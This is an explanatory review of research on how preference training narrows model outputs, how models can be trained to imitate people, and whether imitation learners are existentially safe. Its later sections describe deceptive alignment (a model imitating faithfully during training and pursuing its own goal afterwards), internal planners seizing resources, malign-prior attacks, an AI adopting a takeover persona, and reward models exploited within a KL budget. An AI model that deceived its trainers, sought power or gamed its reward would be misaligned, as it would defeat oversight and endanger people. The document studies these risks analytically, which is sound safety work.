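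A model that ignores an instruction to take the other side may have lost the ability to identify which action that side calls for, or it may still identify the action but give its trained answer anyway. Dierking and colleagues mostly attribute the problem to the first cause, because when a model failed to take the other side on a question, it had usually also failed to identify that side's action. To test this, they trained the collapsed models only to identify which action fits a described side. After a small number of updates, the models could again take either side in more than 90 percent of cases, and they mostly kept their trained default. This combination would suit a developer who wants an assistant to have firm defaults and still be able to speak for other people.

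The models that almost never chose the opposing action could still argue for it in writing. When told to do so, they scored 5.1 on the seven-point scale, down from 6.3 but above the neutral value of 4. The multiple-choice test therefore overstates how much of the opposing view was lost.

Failed recognition also doesn't explain the drop in steerability in a second experiment, which used survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. One-sided training lowered steerability from 46 to 31 percent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent. The same pattern appeared on religious questions. Recognition training still raised steerability on the political questions to 66 percent, but perhaps mainly because the recognition and steering prompts have very similar wording, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

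Recognition training also made the models worse at giving answers in the required form. Seven of the 12 repaired models gave less than 20 percent of their probability to the two permitted answer letters. About 13 percent of the written answers were unusable, and in one run 79 percent were. The steerability score still averaged 95 percent in the five models that kept at least half of their probability on the letters. But a model that often fails to give a proper answer isn't yet a good assistant.

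GPT-4o kept its knowledge of public opinion, while the models Dierking and colleagues trained lost much of their ability to take the other side. Both findings can be right because the training differed. GPT-4o's developers trained it on a huge range of requests, presumably including many to write from a particular point of view. Dierking and colleagues trained each model on a few hundred similar questions and always rewarded the same side, to isolate the effect of one-sided training. Their experiment shows what such training can do, but not how much steerability a typical assistant has lost.

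The studies also measure different abilities. GPT-4o was steerable, because it changed its answer from A to B when the percentages changed, but it couldn't mix the two answers in the right proportion. A program could do the mixing by drawing a perspective at random and telling the model to take it, but only if the model can still take every perspective it is given. GPT-4o's knowledge would therefore be enough to simulate a population, while a model that had been through severe one-sided training would need repair first.

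### Rewarding answers while fixing the mix of views

Recognition training leaves the model's default one-sided. Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent the collapse, called stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses a target distribution q over perspectives, for prompts on which reasonable people differ. If p is the share of the model's answers that express each perspective, training maximizes

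average r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − γ KL(p ‖ q)

where gamma (γ) sets how strongly the model must keep to the target. The first two terms are the standard RLHF objective. With p_RLHF for the mix of perspectives that standard RLHF would produce, the best mix for a perspective s is

p*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−a) q(s)^a, with a = γ / (β + γ)

When gamma is large, a is close to 1, so the target determines the mix of perspectives. Answers that share a perspective keep the same relative probabilities as under standard RLHF. The model could therefore defend coffee as often as the target specifies, while using the defences that labellers like best.

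In the tea example, a model trained with standard RLHF and a beta of 0.1 answers "tea" 99.99 percent of the time. If the target is the human split of 70 to 30, a gamma of 1 lowers that share to 83 percent, and a gamma of 10 lowers it to 72 percent. Training on preferences therefore doesn't have to change how often each view appears, as long as the developer knows the human proportions and puts them into the objective. This counts against the strongest form of the structural view. It doesn't make the model human-like in other respects, because the reward still shapes everything about an answer except its perspective.

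A language model rates each answer on a seven-point scale between two sides, and training compares the ratings with the target. The researchers tried this twice on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Each run rewarded one side of one value and set a target for another value. In one run, the model's default probability for the rewarded side, competitive achievement, rose from 43 to 97 percent, while the divergence of its views on hierarchy from their target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other, the probability for the rewarded side rose from 82 to 91 percent, and the divergence on individualism fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mostly because fewer answers were neutral.

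These results are promising but preliminary. The researchers made up the targets, so the runs don't test whether the method can match a real population. They also pooled the answers to all relevant questions, so a model could meet such a target by always taking one side on half of the questions and the other side on the rest, which isn't how people differ. The results also leave open whether the method preserves steerability.

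### Training models to act like people

Other researchers train models directly on what people do. The best-known example is Centaur, which learned from people's choices in psychological experiments. When Binz and colleagues tested it on the parts of Psych-201 with tasks absent from its training, it predicted people better by an average Cohen's d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). That is about twice the average loss from instruction tuning (0.11) or reasoning training (0.14), though the comparison is rough because the averages cover different experiments.

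How far Centaur generalizes depends on how much the new tasks resemble the old ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, a 2026 critique, argues that anyone interpreting the performance of such a model has to examine its training data carefully. (*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether predicting people's responses shows that a model thinks as they do, but an imitator only needs the predictions.)

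Even a small model can learn to imitate people. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned eight models on Psych-101, the dataset used for Centaur, and tested how well they predicted the responses of new participants in the same experiments. Fine-tuning lowered the loss by 0.19 on average, which means the models gave each human response about 21 percent more probability. After fine-tuning, a model with 14 billion parameters had a loss only 0.02 lower than one with 0.6 billion. Size may matter more in unfamiliar experiments, where the model hasn't been trained on other people's responses to the same task.

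Nothing in Centaur's training keeps it helpful, so its results are weak evidence about whether one model can be both a good assistant and a faithful imitator. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* started from finished assistants instead. About 3,000 human answers were enough to bring the variety of the assistants' responses close to the human level on opinion surveys, but smaller datasets could make it worse. One model that started close to the human level became more than twice as repetitive as people on one survey before it recovered.

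*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also compared models' programs with programs that people had submitted to coding problems. Before this fine-tuning, two Qwen models' programs were more varied than the human ones, and two Gemma models' programs were less varied. Fine-tuning on the human programs moved all four models towards the human level of variety. This is good evidence that imitation training can add or remove variety as needed.

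However, a model can match how varied people's answers are without matching the answers themselves. A model that orders coffee 70 percent of the time and tea 30 percent is exactly as varied as people with the opposite preference. The study's main results also concern variety, not helpfulness, so they don't show whether these models remained good assistants after thousands of survey answers.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested a more demanding kind of steerability, in which a model must work out from examples whom to imitate. For instance, it sees several of one person's survey answers and predicts the next. Instruction tuning significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. But on ordinary tests of ability, tuned models used examples about as well as base models or better. Tuning therefore seems to interfere with learning about a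 particular person from examples, not with learning from examples in general.

Much of the problem was overconfidence. When predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, the tuned Gemma 3 was right 40 percent of the time, nearly as often as its base version, at 42 percent. But its loss was 4.1, compared with 1.5 for the base version, because it gave far too little probability to answers other than its top choice.

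Sorensen and colleagues then trained base models on data from more than 40 sources, including many people's opinions and judgements, using ordinary next-token training on the answers. On multiple-choice tasks from new sources, the trained models had a lower loss than their base versions in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. On free text, they mostly matched the base models. These results are stronger evidence than Centaur's that one round of training can improve imitation on many kinds of task. But the models take a description and examples instead of a conversation, and the training leaves out chat data, so the method improves imitation without producing an assistant.

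### Models that play the user

Companies often test assistants on simulated users, usually by telling another assistant to play the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained base versions of Llama 3 on about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations to write the user's messages, given a short summary of what the user wanted. The models also learned when to end the conversation, whereas assistants playing users rarely end it.

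On conversations from a different dataset, their larger model, UserLM-8b, had a perplexity of 7.4 on what users wrote, compared with 36 for the Llama 3 assistant of the same size. Its opening messages were also about as varied in vocabulary as real users' messages, while GPT-4o's were much less varied. Before this training, the base model had a perplexity of 41, slightly worse than the assistant's, so a base model isn't automatically the better imitator, perhaps because it has had less training on the chat format. But training the base model this way gave a lower perplexity than training the assistant the same way.

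GPT-4o solved 57 percent of coding and mathematics problems when UserLM-8b played the user, compared with 75 percent when another copy of GPT-4o played the user. Naous and colleagues interpret the lower figure as more realistic. A simulator that was confusing but unrealistic would also lower the score, so the perplexity and variety results are better evidence that UserLM-8b resembles real users.

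UserLM-8b is meant to simulate users, and some of the behaviour that makes it good at this would make it a bad assistant. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, the assistant says it doesn't know, and the simulator does well if it avoids giving the answer. Naous and colleagues conclude that developers can train a base model towards "distinct and opposing roles". They also found that better assistants make worse simulated users, which suggests that assistants won't get better at simulating users as they improve.

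### Assistants that keep more variety

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) did check whether their models remained useful. They first found that larger base models write more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models write less varied ones. They attribute this to larger models fitting the narrow fine-tuning data more closely.

Their remedy separates what an answer is about from how the model writes it. During pretraining, short tags before each passage give its topic, setting, characters and so on. During supervised fine-tuning, the example answers also have tags, but the model learns only from the answers. When it receives a request, it first writes tags, which still vary as they did in pretraining, and then writes an answer to match. A request for a story might produce the tag "Baghdad" one time and a very different tag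 the next.

Stories from the base model, which had 2.5 billion parameters, had an entropy of 8.6 on a measure of their content. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 6.9, but the model with tags scored 8.3, so it kept about 85 percent of the variety that ordinary fine-tuning removed. It was also about as useful as the ordinary model, judging by its average of 62.3 percent on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.4 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, and its slightly higher score on grade-school mathematics. However, Springer and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning of small models, so a later stage of preference optimization might still narrow the choice of tags.

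The method also has to start before fine-tuning. When the researchers used tags only in fine-tuning, a model with 1 billion parameters scored 7.1, compared with 6.6 for ordinary fine-tuning and 7.7 for the full method. They conclude that fine-tuning alone can't recover the variety. That may be true of their method, but not in general, since ordinary fine-tuning on human answers restored human-like variety in the survey experiments.

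*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a finished assistant's answers more varied. The prompt assigns the model a numbered role, and training rewards it for good answers that differ from those it gives in other roles. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained Qwen3-8B gave 40 different shades, up from 18. Its average score on seven general tests also rose by 10 percentage points. Without a role number in the prompt, the model answers as a standard assistant, so the same weights can produce either varied or standard answers.

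The tags preserve the variety of the pretraining text, and the numbered roles make answers as different from one another as their quality allows, but neither method is designed to match how people answer. People asked for a shade of blue probably give a few common answers most of the time, so a model that produced 40 shades equally often could match them less closely than one that kept producing "navy".

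### One model or two

One model could in principle be both a good assistant and a faithful imitator, because the exact solution to the RLHF objective applies to each prompt separately. The model could imitate people faithfully when the prompt asks for a simulated person, and give the answers that labellers prefer when the prompt asks for help. A developer would train it on human responses for the first kind of prompt and on preferences for the second, with a marker such as a role number to tell them apart.

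Combining the two roles in one model is difficult because training on one kind of prompt changes answers to other kinds. In Dierking and colleagues' experiment, multiple-choice training changed what models wrote in their own words, even on subjects they hadn't trained on. This generalization makes post-training useful, since developers can't cover every request, but it also means the assistant's habits show up when someone wants the model to write like a realistic person. Whether a marker can limit this effect enough has to be tested in practice, and the success of *Forty Shades of Blue* with numbered roles is encouraging.

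Using separate models avoids the problem and needn't cost much. If a model with 0.6 billion parameters can predict participants in familiar experiments almost as well as one with 14 billion, an imitator adds little to the cost of running a large assistant. The two can also share most of their weights. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) released their model, Centaur, as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works on top of Llama 3.1. A developer could keep one copy of the base model and load one adapter to assist people and another to imitate them.

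Separate models are the better choice today for simulating users, voters or participants in experiments. The best evidence for faithful imitation comes from models trained only to imitate, usually starting from a base model. An assistant may be enough for describing how opinion divides on a question, which a large tuned model can do fairly well. Some tasks need both abilities, such as helping a tenant write a letter that a particular landlord will accept. An assistant could draft several letters, and an imitator could predict the landlord's reply to each. This reverses Kang and colleagues' arrangement, in which a base model writes the candidates and a tuned model chooses among them.

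It is still unclear whether one model can do both, because these studies rarely measure both abilities in the same model. Studies that train on human behaviour mostly report how well the model matches people, while studies that preserve an assistant's abilities measure variety instead of human-likeness. A fair test would use the same base model and the same data to train a single model with a marker, a separate assistant and a separate imitator. It would then compare all three on Psych-201 and in users' judgements.

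## The argument that an AI which imitates people is safe

Faithful imitation is useful for simulating voters or testing chatbots. Some researchers also think it could make very capable AI safe, because people, for all their faults, haven't wiped out humanity. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make this argument about imitation learners, systems trained only to act as their human demonstrators would. It has three premises and a conclusion:

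1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who gained such control would accept human extinction.
3. An advanced imitation learner would probably imitate people well.
4. Therefore, an advanced imitation learner very probably wouldn't take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction.

The conclusion is narrow. An AI that imitates people well might commit fraud or murder, as some people do. Cohen and Hutter also don't extend the argument to reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term. They consider those agents dangerous because developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to treat the two kinds of system differently.

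The third premise requires a model to match people even in rare events, which a low average loss does not guarantee. Suppose a model matches people perfectly, except that in one decision out of a million it does something catastrophic that no person would do. Its average next-token loss rises by only 0.000001, far too little for a test such as Psych-201 to detect, but it would cause about ten catastrophes over ten million decisions. Most of the evidence about imitation concerns average behaviour.

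Cohen and Hutter reply that training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from people, so anyone who expects a catastrophe should explain carefully how that training would fail. They examine six such explanations. In three, a planning component of the system takes over the imitator, and in the other three, the imitator learns a wrong account of where human behaviour comes from.

### A planner inside the imitator

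Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, criticizes the idea of a superintelligence that only answers questions, arguing that even that system would need goals to decide how to think, since it has to choose what information to acquire and which strategies to use. Cohen and Hutter apply this to imitation. Predicting a person very accurately may require choosing where to direct attention, and a part of the system that made those choices to maximize accuracy might do best by seizing the world's resources.

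They answer that this part would have no reason to believe it could affect the world. Its choices have only ever changed the computation behind the next prediction, and its goal is met or missed when that computation ends. A model of consequences that covers only that computation explains all its past experience, and is simpler than one that also covers how a particular computer affects the rest of the Earth. This reply doesn't depend on how accurately the system imitates people. It assumes that learning favours the simpler model and that computers rarely affect their surroundings by accident.

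Yudkowsky made the related point in a 2023 tweet that a system that can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must itself be able to work that out. Cohen and Hutter reply that producing a plan doesn't carry it out. A subroutine might find the emails that would get a computer factory built, but they have no effect until someone sends them. They also note that predicting people requires only the kind of planning people do, which is often a bit lazy. The first reply is weak for an imitator that has an email account, because it does send emails. Its safety then depends on how accurately it imitates the emails a person would send.

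The third objection applies even to a model that imitates people accurately in training. Cohen and Hutter adapt it from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment. A model might have a goal of its own and understand that training would change it if it behaved differently from people. It would then imitate people well during training and pursue that goal afterwards. Good imitation during training would be no evidence of safety, because a deceptive model and an honest one would give the same answers.

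Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper's examples involve reinforcement learning and that it claims only that deception might happen. They also doubt that a model would come to believe it has a future to protect, because imitation training doesn't reward planning beyond the next update. Their second point seems less certain for language models, because their training text includes explanations of how developers train such models. However, a model could predict that text without applying it to itself.

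They also reply that a deceptive part of the network couldn't protect itself from training. To pass as a person, the network must contain a part that predicts people, and during training the deceptive part does nothing useful except approve its predictions. "A rock could do that," they write. Training should therefore gradually put the deceptive part's parameters to better use. This is a good reason to doubt that deception would survive long training on human behaviour, but Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that it isn't conclusive. The argument depends on the network's design and gets more complicated if both parts share parameters.

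### Learning the wrong explanation

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) makes the most direct objection to the third premise. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model trained to imitate them should learn to plan, but probably not in exactly the way humans do. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit. Such a planner could have reasons to seek power that the person never had. Krueger is quite unsure how serious this is and notes that the model's mistakes may be harmless.

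Cohen and Hutter reply that no one in the training data takes over the world to make sure a task gets done, so unlimited planning fits the data badly everywhere. A model that planned like a person in most situations and without limit in a few would be needlessly complicated. If a small change to the model would make it fit people better, training should make that change.

This reply is convincing for a planner that always tries to take over the world, but less so for milder errors. If a model's plans differ from a person's only when it has an opportunity that few people get, the training data would contain almost no such cases, and correcting the error would hardly lower the loss. Training might also produce a general ability to plan before it produces the human limits on planning, which would make a partly trained model more dangerous than a finished one. The reply works only if the model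 already imitates people accurately in the situations where mistakes matter most.

Christiano's 2016 objection concerns an idealized predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced its data, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Some short programs simulate whole universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might guess that someone elsewhere is using such a predictor, and broadcast data hoping to match the predictor's data. If they succeeded, the predictor would come to rely on the program that contains them, and they could then insert a false prediction when it served their interests. Christiano thinks this is a possible problem for real systems, but doesn't claim it is likely.

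According to Cohen and Hutter, the beings would have to choose which world to imitate, and a program could make the same choice directly, without simulating any beings. If leaving them out made the program 20 bits shorter, it would have about a million times as much weight. The forum post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives the beings a better chance. An honest program has to specify where in the universe its data come from, whereas beings who care only about influencing decision makers have already narrowed down the possible places. The post's author still guesses that the attack fails in practice, partly because the beings would need enormous computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes. Both programs fit the past data equally well, so accuracy doesn't help here either. It is also unclear whether the argument applies to neural networks, which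 don't search through all programs.

The last objection comes from a short story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (Branwen, 2022). An AI reads about an evil AI called Clippy, notices that its situation is similar, assigns a 0.001 percent probability to being Clippy, and begins to act as Clippy would. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model trained on human writing has no reason to adopt this idea unless its prompt starts such a story. Even then, it would write what a human author would write, and human authors don't know how to take over the world.

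This reply works only if the model reproduces the limits of people's abilities as well as their habits. The reply is also weaker for a model connected to the internet, because a novelist who knows about computer security could write a break-in that works. However, the AI in the story isn't a pure imitator, because it also learns from rewards. It acts on a tiny probability of being Clippy because the reward for being Clippy would be enormous. An imitator with the same belief would act like Clippy only about once in 100,000 times, though that would still be far too often for a system with millions of users.

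### An imitator that asks for help

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) design an imitator that hands decisions back to its demonstrator when it is unsure, rather than assume that an imitator will be accurate. The imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator. Each has a weight and gives a probability for every action in every situation. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the hypotheses that gave that action a high probability gain weight.

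Before acting, the imitator consults only the leading hypotheses. A hypothesis counts as leading if its weight is at least a fraction τ of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives it:

P(imitator does a) = min over leading hypotheses H of P(a | H, history)

These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

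Suppose that under one leading hypothesis the demonstrator orders tea 70 percent of the time and coffee 30 percent, and under another the split is 60 to 40. The imitator uses the lower probability for each drink, so it orders tea 60 percent of the time and coffee 30 percent, and asks the remaining 10 percent. If the demonstrator always orders tea under one hypothesis and always orders coffee under the other, both lower probabilities are zero, so the imitator always asks.

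An ordinary language model might not distinguish these cases. If it gave "always tea" a weight of 0.7 and "always coffee" 0.3, it would predict tea with 70% probability, just as it would if it were certain that the demonstrator varies and picks tea 70% of the time. Base models are often well calibrated, but calibration isn't enough for this proposal, because the imitator must also detect when it is uncertain how the demonstrator behaves.

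As long as the true description of the demonstrator is among the leading hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. The imitator also sometimes asks the demonstrator to act instead. If it asks with probability θ, any action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator always acted. These factors multiply over many steps, so the imitator stays close to the demonstrator only if it asks less and less often.

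Cohen and colleagues prove that it does. Over an endless run, the expected sum of θ³ is at most

|A| τ⁻³ (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the weight that the true hypothesis had at the start. The imitator may never stop asking altogether, but its requests must become rarer. The chance that the true hypothesis ever drops out of the leading group is at most τ/w.

Their main result is an upper limit on the probability of an event under the imitator, provided the true hypothesis stays in the leading group. This limit approaches zero as the probability that the event would happen if the demonstrator acted the whole time approaches zero. They also limit KL(imitator ‖ demonstrator), which, unlike the next-token loss, heavily penalizes an imitator for doing what the demonstrator never would.

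Most earlier proofs about imitation assume that the world restarts after each attempt, as if a crashed self-driving car were replaced with a new one. This proof allows mistakes to have permanent consequences. In a small simulation, the imitator took over from a travel agent who chose restaurants for three clients, any of whom would leave for good if the choices stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses and asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps. No client left in any of 20 runs. Clients made requests in only about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help in about 4 percent of the steps where it had a real choice.

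### What the guarantee requires

The proof assumes that one of the imitator's hypotheses describes the demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, because any computer model of a person will be somewhat wrong. If every hypothesis is wrong in the same way, their predictions agree and the imitator doesn't ask the demonstrator. The proof also assumes that an action has the same effects whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it, and that the demonstrator is available to answer in time.

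Developers would also have to set τ well below w without knowing w, and Cohen and colleagues can't offer general guidance on how to do this. To keep the chance of losing the true hypothesis below one in a million, τ must be less than a millionth of w. That raises the limit on asking by a factor of 10¹⁵ compared with a τ of one-tenth of w.

The guarantee is very loose even in easy cases. Suppose there are only two actions, the true hypothesis starts with half the total weight, and τ is 0.05. Over a million steps, the limit on an event's probability is below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of causing it is less than about 1 in 10^428,000. The imitator may do far better than this, as it seemed to in the travel example, but the proof doesn't give a usable safety margin.

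The number of questions could also be a problem. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about the result, Christiano imagined many wrong hypotheses that each behave properly until a different moment. Each question might then eliminate only one of them, so the number of questions could grow in proportion to 1/w. Christiano thought w was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴ for a human demonstrator. Cohen replied that ordinary observations should quickly eliminate most wrong hypotheses, because few of them would correctly predict even one paragraph of a person's writing. After that, the important quantity is the ratio of the treacherous hypotheses' weight to the true one's. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that this ratio was 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

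The computational obstacle is just as serious. Cohen and colleagues show that the imitator is computable if its hypotheses are limited to programs that run fast enough, but it would still have to compare an astronomical number of them. Training a neural network is more like searching for one good hypothesis and then using only that one. Christiano expects efficient methods in general to work this way, which would leave no other hypotheses to disagree with the leading one.

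A substitute that takes less computation is to train several imitators and ask for help when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues in which this method made an imitator more robust. But networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and the proof doesn't cover them.

### Consulting copies of one person

One trustworthy imitator might not be able to solve problems that are too hard for a person. To get more ability out of imitation, Christiano proposed HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person receives a question and can pass parts of it to simulated copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. A question about a new drug might become thousands of smaller questions about chemistry, side effects and statistics, each simple enough for one copy to answer.

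Using many copies of an imitator requires much greater fidelity than using one, because small errors multiply. Suppose each copy's answer can be up to 1 percent more likely under the imitator than under the real person. A particular combination of 1,000 answers, including a disastrous one, could then be about 21,000 times as likely under the imitator. If the excess per answer is 0.1 percent, the combination is at most 2.7 times as likely. Christiano therefore suggests that the permitted error may have to shrink in proportion to 1/N for N copies. He expects that the number of questions put to the real person would have to grow at least as fast as the permitted error shrinks.

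HCH therefore most needs its copies to imitate the human accurately in rare cases. Other copies might catch an ordinary mistake, but one cleverly harmful answer could mislead every copy that relies on it. Average behaviour still affects the quality of the final answers.

Christiano thinks that even a faithful simulation of HCH is "probably not aligned", meaning that it might not act as its users want. A person who sees only a small part of a problem may do reasonable work that contributes to a result they would never have approved. Individuals haven't destroyed humanity, but that is only weak evidence about what a vast organization of identical people, cut off from everyone else, would do.

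### Predicting a world instead of a person

A developer can also leave the imitator as a general predictor and choose carefully what it predicts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a model of the world whose only information is what reaches its training data. A prompt serves as evidence that a certain text exists, and the model infers what kind of world would contain that text. A user could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the report written a year later. To predict the report, the model would have to infer what the researcher did during that year.

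The inference can go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. If the prompt says that Evan Hubinger is leaving the San Francisco Bay Area, a model that knows little about him might infer that he is going home to his family, while a model that knows he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there has been an earthquake. Similarly, a request for a brilliant research paper from 2040 might lead the model to infer that an AI wrote it. The model would then predict what that AI would write, which could be dangerous if the AI were malicious. Base models, including Olmo 3's, already learn from some AI-written text, so this inference wouldn't be far-fetched.

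Hubinger and colleagues think the danger is manageable if developers choose prompts that lead the model to predict people. They expect it to be easier to make a model pursue prediction than other goals, because prediction is a simple objective. They also assume the model makes each prediction as accurate as possible without steering events to make later predictions easier.

For this proposal to work, the model must be accurate about who is speaking, especially when the prompt describes something that has never happened. Its average loss on ordinary web pages is a poor measure of that accuracy. Reliable uncertainty estimates would also help, because a user could reject an answer if they showed a substantial chance that its supposed author was an AI.

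Greater accuracy can even make the answer more dangerous, because a faithful prediction is only as safe as the person or system it predicts. *formal inner alignment prospectus*, a forum post, imagines asking a model what a villain called Dr Nefarious will do. To do its job, the model must predict correctly, but then Dr Nefarious can influence the user by choosing what to do.

### People with new powers

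The first premise of Cohen and Hutter's argument may show only that people have been too weak to take control of humanity. In a forum discussion of their paper, a commenter called Matthew argues that there is no data on what people would do if they suddenly could take control. He agrees that imitators are probably safe, but mainly because they are unlikely to become powerful enough to be dangerous.

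The person who posted the paper replied that most people don't want unlimited power, and that someone given 10 million dollars would be more likely to invest it than to risk it for a chance at 10 trillion. They also argued that people tend to gain power gradually, so a good imitator would too, and that many other imitators would be there to resist one that didn't. Matthew was unconvinced. He said he would be surprised if fewer than 10 percent of people wanted 10 trillion dollars without others' broad consent, assuming they could get and spend it.

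This objection counts more against the hope that imitators would be good rulers than against Cohen and Hutter's conclusion, which is about extinction, because even most tyrants want subjects. It also reveals a problem with the third premise. If no person has ever faced a situation, there is no human behaviour to compare with the imitator's, so nobody can check whether it is imitating well. A commenter on another forum post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, worries that people aren't safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that their imitations therefore wouldn't be either.

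An imitator could easily end up in such circumstances. Developers could run it much faster than human thought, or make a million copies that all respond to a temptation the same way. Cohen and Hutter's argument is most convincing for an imitator that does a familiar job with roughly the powers people in that job have.

### Whether imitation limits ability

Developers may not want an imitator that is safe because it is no more capable than a person. Matthew points out that there are countless ways to make an AI safe by making it weak, and considers weakness an unsound basis for safety in the long run. Having a safe imitator won't stop a company from building something stronger by other means.

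The limit isn't strict. A thousand imitators of a good engineer, working day and night, could finish projects that no single engineer could, and HCH is meant to go further. Hubinger and colleagues expect careful prompting to produce abilities at or slightly above human level, for instance by predicting the results of long research projects. But each of these methods gains ability by moving further from what people have been observed to do, which makes it harder to check how faithfully the model imitates them.

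Rewards can take a model further than imitation can, because a developer can reward results that no demonstrator could have shown the model how to reach. A person can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria, for example, without being able to produce either. One compromise between the two methods is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the highest-scoring share of the actions an imitator might take. A more common compromise is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty that keeps the model near an imitator. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail to prevent the behaviour it is supposed to rule out.

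## What preference training does to the argument from imitation

Cohen and Hutter's argument applies to models that developers train only to act as people do. Preference training pushes a model towards answers that score well, whether or not a person would give them. Developers who tune a model this way can no longer assume the argument's premise, that the model imitates people well. No human has ever taken control of humanity, but that is evidence about a model only if the model acts as people do.

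A tuned assistant starts by imitating text and then learns from rewards, so it lies somewhere between a pure imitator and the long-term planning agents that Cohen and Hutter consider dangerous. It may well be safe, but the argument from imitation covers it only if there is some reason to think that tuning leaves the model close to people where a departure could be catastrophic. The reason usually given is the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from a frozen copy of its starting point.

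### What a KL budget allows

Suppose an act has probability p under the frozen copy and probability a under the tuned model. The tuned model's divergence from the copy is then at least

a log(a/p) + (1 − a) log[(1 − a)/(1 − p)]

and it is exactly this much if tuning changes nothing except how often the act happens. For an act that goes from one in a billion to even odds, this gives

0.5 log(500,000,000) + 0.5 log(0.5) = 9.7

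in nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, 9.7 nats is less than 0.01 per token. Raising the same act to one in 100 takes only 0.15 nats, because the divergence is an average over what the tuned model does, and an act it seldom performs adds little to the average.

Beta determines how much reward it takes to cause such a change. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, a lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds by exp(lead/β). If all the alternatives earn equal reward, the one-in-a-billion act needs a lead of 2.1 to reach even odds when beta is 0.1, but only 0.21 when beta is 0.01. A reward model would learn a lead of 0.21 from labellers who preferred the act 55% of the time, perhaps because they didn't notice what was wrong with it.

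Developers could strengthen the penalty by raising beta, but then the model would learn less. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) finds that the penalty must be weak for a model to improve substantially, and that a weak penalty starts to pull the model back only after it has moved a long way. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for training such models, leaves it out because these models' behaviour can move far from the starting model's anyway. Even where developers keep the penalty, it usually ties the model to its SFT version, not to a pure imitator of people.

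The penalty does protect against some errors in the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for strings of tokens that a reward model overrates. If a model used the best string they found in 1 percent of its answers, its divergence from Llama 2 would be 13 nats, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. The string was so unlikely under Llama 2 (a log-probability of −1,340) that the penalty for using it would outweigh the gain in reward. By comparison, a one-in-a-billion act has a log-probability of −21. The penalty is therefore much better at preventing gibberish than harmful acts that are merely improbable under the starting model.

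Kwa and colleagues also prove that the penalty can fail completely when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, which roughly means that enormous errors aren't very rare. Suppose some useless answer got a reward of a million. Giving it once in 100,000 times would add 10 to the average reward. If the starting model gave that answer once in a billion times, the change would add less than 0.0001 nats to the penalty. The model could get a very high reward this way without becoming any more useful. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, and a reward that is always 0 or 1 can't contain enormous errors. This failure is therefore less of a concern for current training than the earlier example, in which a lead of 0.21 was enough.

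### Limiting every act instead of the average

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent with a stricter limit, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. The designer starts with a distribution of actions, for example weighted by how likely a person is to take each one, and ranks the actions by expected usefulness. The quantilizer then picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution, such as the top 10 percent when q is 0.1.

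Each action in the top fraction q has its probability divided by q, and every other action's probability falls to zero. So no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, and expected harm of any kind the designer forgot to include in the ranking also rises by a factor of at most 1/q.

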